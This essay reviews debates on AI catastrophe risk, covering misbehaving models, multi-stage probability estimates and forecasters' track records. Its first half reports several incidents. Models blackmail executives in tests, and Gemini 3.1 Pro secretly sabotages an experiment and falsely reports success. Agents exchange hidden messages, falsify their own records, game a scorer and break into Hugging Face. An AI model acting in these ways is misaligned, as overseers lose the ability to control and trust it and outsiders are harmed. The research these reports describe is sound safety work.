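A model that finished training in October 2026 came mostly from research done in the months before, when agents were weaker and researchers used them less. Whatever that autumn's agents contributed will show up mainly in the models of 2027. If those models improve at about the 2026 pace, despite several times as much work by better agents, that would be strong evidence that the feedback loop is weak. If the pace has doubled again and computing power hasn't grown any faster than usual, it will be much harder to argue that nobody has observed self-improvement in the strict sense. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of this kind.

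## What the behavior of current models shows about their values

How dangerous a loss of control would be depends largely on the AI's values. Nobody can examine the values of a superintelligence, so both sides look for clues in today's models. Those models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on tasks and, in July 2026, broken into another company's computers. The two sides draw opposite conclusions from mostly the same incidents.

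Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives a model strange goals that it can mostly satisfy by being helpful. Barnett and colleagues think models pick up human faults from human writing. A model might also seek high scores because training rewards them. Or it might have no stable goals, in which case its worst actions are more like slips than attempts to achieve something. These explanations lead to different predictions.

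| Why the model misbehaves | When it should happen | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Training hides alien goals | When the model has new options or expects to get away with it | Very little, since training removes the signs and leaves the goals |
| It learned human faults from text | When the situation resembles something people have written about | Better examples of how to behave |
| Training rewarded cheating | When a score is at stake and honest work is failing | Better scoring |
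| It has no stable goals | Unpredictably, with different results each time | Making the model more reliable |

More than one row can be true of the same model. After one update, ChatGPT became extremely flattering, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as evidence of alien drives. But people flatter too, and a model will learn to flatter if the people scoring its answers enjoy it. The first row is the hardest to test, which is partly why critics call the theory unfalsifiable.

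Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that models act very strangely when people feed them "jailbreaks", odd inputs designed to defeat their safety training. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to work where someone picks its inputs to confuse it. That's fair, but a model can get into a strange situation without anyone trying to confuse it, as happened in July 2026 on a benchmark that included some impossible tasks.

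### Blackmail in a made-up company

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from many developers worked as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known test, the model read the company's email and learned that someone planned to shut it down and that this person was having an affair. Models often blackmailed the person.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such behavior in Anthropic's own models. They considered whether training had rewarded it by accident, or whether it had spread from training in other skills. They think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. Given tools and a dramatic situation, the model fell back on depictions of AIs in its training data, many of them from science fiction.

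They have decent evidence for this. In one test the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it behaved badly quite often as Claude too. Training on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs helped, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A larger set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. So the second row of the table fits this case well, although the model seems to have been imitating a fictional AI.

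The researchers also compared several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22 percent of the time across three tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. The rate fell to 3 percent when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 percent with more examples. Training on chats in which the AI only advises a user facing a dilemma worked equally well with 1/28 of the data.

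This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training only teaches a model to pass a specific test, because the AI in those chats faced no temptation. But training can also improve a model's test results without improving its behavior much in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. It still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on.

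### What an artificial scenario can show

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six companies in new scenarios. In one, the model is a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The project's leader has overruled its objection to an experiment that would leave an AI unable to say it no longer consents. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one of the secret cases, it reported that the experiment had run successfully and admitted the truth only when questioned directly.

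Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. But all ten sometimes openly blocked or changed the experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs. The motive is familiar, since people also break rules for causes they believe in, but the models still did not do what the project's leader had instructed.

The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their results therefore show how models can fail but provide little evidence of how often they would fail in ordinary use. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model that never sabotages anything in those runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16 percent.

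Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. This is no clear sign that suspicion affected its behavior, but the sample is tiny, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

A few such incidents have happened outside tests. Lynch and colleagues describe one in which a volunteer on a software project rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

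### Bad behavior that spreads

Researchers have also studied where bad values come from by creating them on purpose. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave people insecure code without warning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humanity. It did this about a fifth of the time on a chosen set of questions. The effect disappeared when the people in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was just as insecure.

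The model had apparently learned what kind of assistant would deceive its users, and then behaved like that assistant everywhere. That character is familiar rather than alien, since machines that enslave humanity are common in human fiction and the Nazis, whom the model sometimes praised, are part of human history. But few programmers would have guessed that training a model on bad code would lead it to praise Nazis. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a model's motives can differ greatly from what its developers trained, even when those motives are familiar.

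If stories about well-behaved AIs can make a model behave better, other stories could presumably make one behave worse, and a person or program screening training data for harmful material might not catch them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is better evidence of how models behave in practice because nobody set it up to tempt a model into attacking another company. OpenAI had put tens of thousands of agents to work on a benchmark of hacking tasks and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them access to its records.

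The trouble began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board.

When the agents broke in, they had already found a way to work out the answers. They had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they wanted to learn how it worked and then fool it. Wijk and colleagues classified this as the main motive of about 60 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These numbers are rough because an AI classified the motives and the investigators had little time to check its work.

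The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had found the answers, so they could have submitted the answers days earlier and received full marks.

This fits the third row of the table very well. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced it. METR (2025) had already found models cheating on its tests while aware that users wouldn't want them to.

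But a desire for a high score doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of getting one, because the results might help other agents. Many of them thought their chances were already gone, but some still had large budgets left. OpenAI suspects that the agents' tendency to communicate came from training in which agents work as a team. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this mixture of motives, which looks like the one Yudkowsky and Soares imagine in their barn-painting robot.

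The incident also gives modest support to the idea of instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure, which could be useful for many purposes. The only reported purpose was to beat a benchmark.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. One declined because it considered the attack malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a person and at most six that considered doing so.

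### Loss of control or poor security

Riemer and Peter blamed OpenAI's security before that investigation came out. Haldar makes a similar case in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, using its findings. Some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, and Haldar argues that no agent should ever be able to touch that record. He adds that ordinary monitoring of network traffic should have raised the alarm. OpenAI's timeline supports him. One of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people handling a related security incident in early July didn't know what was going on.

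Poor security explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face, but not why they did. If a bank left its vault open and 700 employees stole from it, the bank would have a problem with its staff as well as its security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

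People could still stop the agents, so the incident was not a loss of control in that sense. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, and OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs after an alarm on July 19. But by then 11 days had passed since the agents rebuilt their message board, and none had chosen to end the incident by telling anyone. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", which seems about right.

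The agents falsified records to deceive an automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring, because an AI with a secret long-term plan would have had good reason to worry about people finding out. However, the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

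### Coherent goals or random errors

The agents were persistent but somewhat disorganized. Some got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Many couldn't explain how breaking into Hugging Face would help and were just looking for something interesting.

Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of this random kind. Their definition is

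incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

where bias is the part of the error that repeats on every attempt and variance is the part that changes. A kitchen scale that always reads 10 grams too high has an incoherence of 0. One that is equally likely to read 10 grams too high or 10 grams too low has an incoherence of 1. An AI that steadily pursued a wrong goal would be like the first scale.

They found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size was mixed, but larger models were more incoherent in several experiments. They therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the sustained pursuit of a bad goal. GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent in one of the scenarios by Lynch and colleagues. It helped a startup founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors in one run and refused in another. In a third, it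 helped him and then secretly warned the investors.

This is a problem for the view that current models already have fixed alien goals, but it's less reassuring about what the models might do. The measure can count an agent's behavior as random even if the agent adopts a bad goal in one run and pursues it stubbornly for a week, because the next run may go differently. Rare failures also become common when a company runs enough agents. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting something harmful, the chance that at least one will is over 99.9 percent. In July, a single agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board.

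### Whether developers can correct the faults

If bad behavior comes from gaps in training, developers should be able to fix a lot of it. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment in which AI agents did this work (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The agents proposed training methods and data to fix ten measurable faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

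They found improvements for all ten without making the models less capable, Anthropic reports. For deception, the AI's best method closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with the AI's method and 68 with the human researchers' method. The AI's methods also worked on tests that the researchers had withheld, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

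That is strong evidence, at least in small models, against the view that such faults are too deep for training to fix. Barnett and colleagues can fairly cite it as support for gradual correction. But the agents needed a score to improve, and the worst failure Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind doesn't show up in any score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that handing alignment research to AI could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the AIs doing it aren't trying to sabotage the work.

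### Systems that could resist correction

Developers could retrain or shut down every model in these studies if they noticed a problem. The results therefore can't show what a model would do after developers could no longer correct it, which is the situation the one-try argument is about.

The agents in July came closest to it, because for several days they had powers that nobody had meant to give them. They used that time to try to fool a scorer, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden wish to take over the world. But they couldn't have taken over the world, so they might have had such a wish without showing it. Wijk and colleagues also had no mandate to study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

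Human-like faults wouldn't guarantee safety either. An AI that cheats because training rewarded cheating, and helps other AIs because training rewarded teamwork, could resist being switched off in the middle of a task without having alien values. The July agents already treated the scorer as an obstacle to get around, and nobody knows whether a more capable successor would treat its developers the same way.

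## Do many uncertain steps make catastrophe improbable?

Critics have found something to doubt in nearly every step of both forecasts. Richard Hanania argues in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* that if catastrophe requires every step, skeptics need to be right about only one of them, and they don't have to know which. If ten independent objections each had a 20 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. The forecast would then probably be false, even though each objection was weak.

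The table shows the chance that every step happens, if each step has the stated chance once the earlier ones have happened.

| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

Six steps in a row that are each likely, at 70 percent, have only a 12 percent chance of all happening. Even at 90 percent each, the chance is 53 percent. Anyone who is 90 percent sure of an outcome that needs six steps must be more than 98 percent sure of the average step. This is a serious problem for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its conclusion as certain, if the book's argument really has that many steps.

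Hanania tries the method on eight views that don't sound crazy to him, with probabilities he says he made up. They include AI research stagnating (35 percent), alignment turning out to be easy (30 percent) and superintelligences keeping one another in check (10 percent). The chance that all eight are wrong is 12 percent. After allowing for the possibility that nothing can be done or that politics prevents action, he puts the chance of a catastrophe that people could do something about at 4 percent. He thinks that's high enough for some people to work on the problem.

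Hanania admits that anyone could divide the arguments differently, and that two pairs on his list overlap. If each pair is counted once, using the higher figure where the two differ, his 12 percent becomes 22 percent. A bigger problem is that an objection can be correct without being enough to prevent catastrophe. Hanania gives a 25 percent chance that greater intelligence brings rapidly diminishing advantages, but even if it does, millions of fast copies might be dangerous with no more than human intelligence.

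One reader of his essay replied that AI could kill us in many ways, and that one is enough. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 20 percent chance, the same calculation that made doom 11 percent likely would make it 89 percent likely. The arithmetic is correct both times, so the dispute is about whether doom requires every step on a list to happen or only one.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

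Yudkowsky thinks people can use this method to make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages, giving each a middling probability and multiplying. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy", and his best-known example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes him as saying that a 50 percent chance of surviving each one gives 2 percent overall.

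One surprise doesn't prove the forecast was bad, since events with a 2 percent chance happen one time in fifty. The online entry *multiple stage fallacy* gives better evidence. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Prediction markets then gave him a 75 percent chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures implied only a 25 percent chance that he would pass both remaining stages.

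The entry blames three errors, one of which is failing to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages. Silver needed to estimate Trump's chances in the last stages assuming Trump had already won the first four. That's hard even for people who know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes people's beliefs much less than experiencing it.

Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, and an 80 percent chance that he was a weak one, with a 40 percent chance of passing each stage. Taken separately, every stage then has a 50 percent chance (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4), as Silver assumed. But each success makes it more likely that Trump is strong, which raises his chance at the next stage.

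| Stage | Taken separately | Given the earlier successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 87% |
| All six | 1.6% | 11% |

The correct product is seven times as high. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two stages is 72 percent, close to the markets' estimate. These inputs benefit from hindsight, but Silver later reached a similar figure. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 2 or 5 percent had been too low and that 10 or 15 percent would have been "entirely appropriate".

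Accounting for how earlier steps affect later ones can also lower the combined probability. Trump's early wins made his later ones more likely, but if an AI did a huge amount of damage, frightened governments might act and make a complete takeover less likely.

Another error is reluctance to give any stage a high probability. The markets' 75 percent required something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention after that. Without a market behind them, those estimates would have sounded overconfident, especially to people who have read about overconfidence. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms accuses a blogger of this error for dividing the argument for doom into five stages and getting a low probability. Harms points out that even 90 percent at every stage gives only 59 percent overall, but that result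 is correct if all five stages are necessary and 90 percent is right for each.

The last error is to leave out other routes to the same result. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he did not have to pass Silver's sixth stage. Removing one stage with a 50 percent chance doubles the overall probability. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of listing so many routes to an event that it looks almost certain, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains.

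Yudkowsky concludes that people shouldn't reason this way and calls it "a doomed methodology". That goes too far, because the probability that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities, whether or not people are good at estimating them. Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman for using the method to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He says he wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add extra stages, and that going through the steps keeps people from assuming that a plan will go smoothly.

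### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the most careful use of the method on AI. Carlsmith estimates how likely AI systems with three properties are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true.

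| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
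| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the result. His estimate varied between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Using low or high figures for every premise gave a range from about 1 to 40 percent. He also treats the estimate as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for example if a company released a dangerous system by accident. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

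Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praises the report but thinks its estimate of 5 percent is much too low. He suspects that the method produced this number, because someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each step will drift toward 50 percent. Multiplying those probabilities gives 1 in 64 for six steps and 1 in 8 for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent is close to the geometric mean of those two results.

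This suspicion is reasonable, but it can't explain most of their disagreement because Carlsmith also gives a version with only three premises, and Soares assigns his own probabilities to those.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones cause a catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
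| All three | 5% | 77% |

Carlsmith and Soares use the same three premises, but their answers differ by a factor of 17. If Carlsmith accepted Soares's figures for the last two premises and kept his own for the first, he would get 59 percent. So they disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and whether people would stop a dangerous system. Soares got 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six. He takes the drop as a sign that he hasn't fully corrected for the fallacy.

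Soares's better argument is that some underlying cause may connect the steps, as Trump's strength did. Carlsmith agrees that this could matter and suggests possible causes, including very fast progress and a general inability of governments and companies to cope. But he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and how well the world responds to the problem. He also argues that some predictions come true only if many separate things happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack, and that multiplying the probabilities in such cases is not a fallacy.

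Soares then treats survival as the outcome that needs several steps. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replies that people might survive without all three, for instance if a mediocre research community solves an easy problem. He's right. A step belongs in the product only if the outcome can't happen without it, and this applies to arguments for doom too.

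By late 2026, much of the doubt about Carlsmith's first two premises had disappeared. AI had proved famous theorems and carried out its own hacking campaign, and companies were competing to sell agents. If both premises are now true, multiplying his other 2021 figures gives about 10 percent (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95), nearly double his original estimate, without any change in his view of alignment.

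But those other figures probably shouldn't stay the same. If AI arrives decades before 2070, people will have less time to make it safe, and Soares says he would give much better odds if it arrived after that date. In 2021 Carlsmith listed behavior that should get people's attention, such as breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorized access to resources and manipulating the source of a reward. The July 2026 agents did or tried to do all three. That is evidence that current training methods don't reliably prevent unintended power-seeking, and it gives people a chance to respond before more capable systems arrive.

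A forecast's conditions can matter as much as its number. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano, who helped invent a training method used for ChatGPT, hopes we will do better than that. Carlsmith's 5 percent already accounts for the chance that people will be careful and the chance that nobody will build such systems by 2070, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

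### Whether the explosion is a necessary step

None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions an intelligence explosion, and he thinks serious risks could arise without one. According to *Summary*, the digest of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument for existential risk does depend on the singularity hypothesis, so doubts about an explosion should make us less worried. Some readers objected that AI could become capable enough to be dangerous without improving itself. The paper doesn't deny this, but treats arguments that don't need an explosion as different arguments that would have to be assessed separately.

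An explosion is therefore only one route to loss of control, and a forecaster should add up the probabilities of the different routes instead of multiplying everything by the chance of an explosion. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* distinguishes extreme takeoffs from rapid but more limited gains, which suggests a sensible way to divide the routes. The probabilities below are invented to show how the sum works.

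| Course of AI progress | Chance it happens | Chance people then lose control | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme explosion | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Rapid but limited self-improvement | 35% | 20% | 7% |
| Steady progress | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.5% |

Someone who treated the extreme explosion as a necessary step would put the risk of catastrophe at 2.5 percent, or at zero if Thorstad persuaded them that such an explosion was impossible. But with the other routes included, ruling out the extreme case lowers the total only from 15.5 to about 14 percent. Whether growth could be hyperbolic would matter much more to someone who thought steady progress was almost perfectly safe.

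Noah Smith doubts that an explosion would look very different from what is already happening. In his November 2026 essay, he points out that in three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated all human mathematicians, and that people don't count this as an explosion. At the present pace, he expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He had written in September, when introducing Naam's article, that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" with or without an explosion.

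Smith is right that steady progress can lead to AI powerful enough to take control. But he also says that if progress is steady, slowing AI down might give alignment research time to catch up, whereas an explosion would leave that research behind at once. If so, an explosion would still be more dangerous than steady progress.

Steady progress in AI's abilities could also have sudden effects. Soares says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. He thinks AI might similarly go quickly from being unable to do something dangerous to being able to do it. Carlsmith finds that example fairly convincing, but notes that many technologies start out bad and improve gradually. The first powered airplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and airplanes needed years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic.

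How much safer slower progress would make us depends on how people respond to warnings along the way. Soares expects people to waste them. He points out that even after the coronavirus pandemic, he saw no prospect of a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although few people have a stake in that research, whereas AI has far richer defenders. Carlsmith thinks an AI that killed 50 million people would provoke an extreme reaction, possibly including worldwide research bans. He notes that much smaller disasters, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, changed how people treated nuclear power. Soares accepts that such a disaster might provoke that reaction, though he doubts that we will see an AI that can kill 50 million people but not everyone.

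Carlsmith isn't confident that smaller warnings would be enough. Climate change, for example, was still getting worse when he wrote, though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s. More capable AI may also give fewer warnings even if developers haven't fixed the underlying problem, because it can better predict which misbehavior people will notice.

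## How the forecasts of both sides have fared

Carlsmith and Soares reached their numbers by judgment, and we can now compare some past judgments about AI with what happened. Until about 2010, forecasters' most common mistake was to expect human-level AI too soon. Since 2020, AI has more often improved faster than forecasters expected, at least on tests.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions that gave a date, and found that experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Many forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg may have done better around 2000, when both chose the late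 2020s. But the late 2020s aren't over, and with so many predictions on record, a few would look good by luck.

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s now looks too slow. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10 percent chance by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052 of "transformative" AI, meaning AI as important as the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds Cotra's premises impressively correct but the date about twenty years too late. That verdict is partly a forecast, since AI hasn't yet changed the world that much. But a similar model by Tom Davidson, which originally gave 2040, gives the late 2020s or early 2030s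 with newer figures for computing power and algorithms.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was the largest systematic comparison of forecasters. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had proven records on short-term questions, and 89 experts. Over four stages they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good arguments.

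Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so on distant questions the institute rewarded people for guessing what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median estimates:

| AI causes this by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 3% |

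The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds over months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

There are reasons to distrust both groups' forecasts. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out. The people who were best at guessing others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. This is only weak support for the superforecasters, because they were better mainly at guessing one another's answers, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

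Very small probabilities are also hard to put into numbers. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An employee of the institute thought the choice of format would affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested that.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

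| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

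Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters average 0.081 on a different set of questions.

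Both groups scored very badly on the olympiad question, but the Brier score understates the difference between their forecasts. The experts thought gold was almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet their score is only about an eighth lower.

As with Silver's forecast about Trump, one surprise is only weak evidence that a forecast was bad, but four in the same direction are harder to excuse. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But better language models help with all four questions, so it is fairer to say that both groups made one big mistake about the speed of AI progress than four separate ones.

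Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so neither group was simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The superforecasters would probably have worried somewhat more about extinction if they had known how fast AI would improve. In a survey after the tournament, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if cheap AI could replace all human labor by 2070, compared with 0.225 percent without that assumption. But the experts' estimate also rose, from 2 to 6 percent, so the two groups still differed by a factor of six even when they imagined the same powerful AI. Most of their disagreement was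 therefore about what such an AI would do, which nothing before mid-2025 could test. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about long-term risk.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published a much more specific forecast, *AI 2027*, with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others. The scenario begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants, though specialized agents are starting to save programmers hours or even days. Coding becomes increasingly automated in 2026. During 2027, AI takes over all the coding at the leading company, then the research, and becomes superintelligent.

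The scenario has two endings. In one, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centers. In the other, people align it, and a few dozen technology magnates and American officials hold most of the power.

Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for an explosion had already moved to 2028 and that others on the team had later dates. Many readers thought the team was predicting 2027, which Kokotajlo still considered the most likely single year. The most likely year can come before the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 a 15 percent chance, 2029 a 12 percent chance and 2030 a 10 percent chance, with the rest spread over later years, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the total doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80 percent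 of the futures the team considered possible.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model behind the date for automated coding. The model extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The team gave about 40 percent of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon doubles infinitely many times within 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

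The date when that curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. One reader ran the whole simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal's main objection was that the team had chosen the curve in advance and given weak reasons for it. The original model also treated the 10 percent and the starting horizon as exact, although the result depends heavily on the 10 percent and METR's measurements have wide error bars. To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them. Both fitted about equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months.

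titotal also found that a graph the team had shared as its prediction didn't come from the model. Lifland accepted this and some of the other criticisms. In July 2025, after corrections to the model and new evidence that AI could slow programmers down, he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

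These faults are serious enough that the model's simulations gave readers little reason to believe the date unless they already expected AI progress to accelerate. The faults don't show that the date was wrong.

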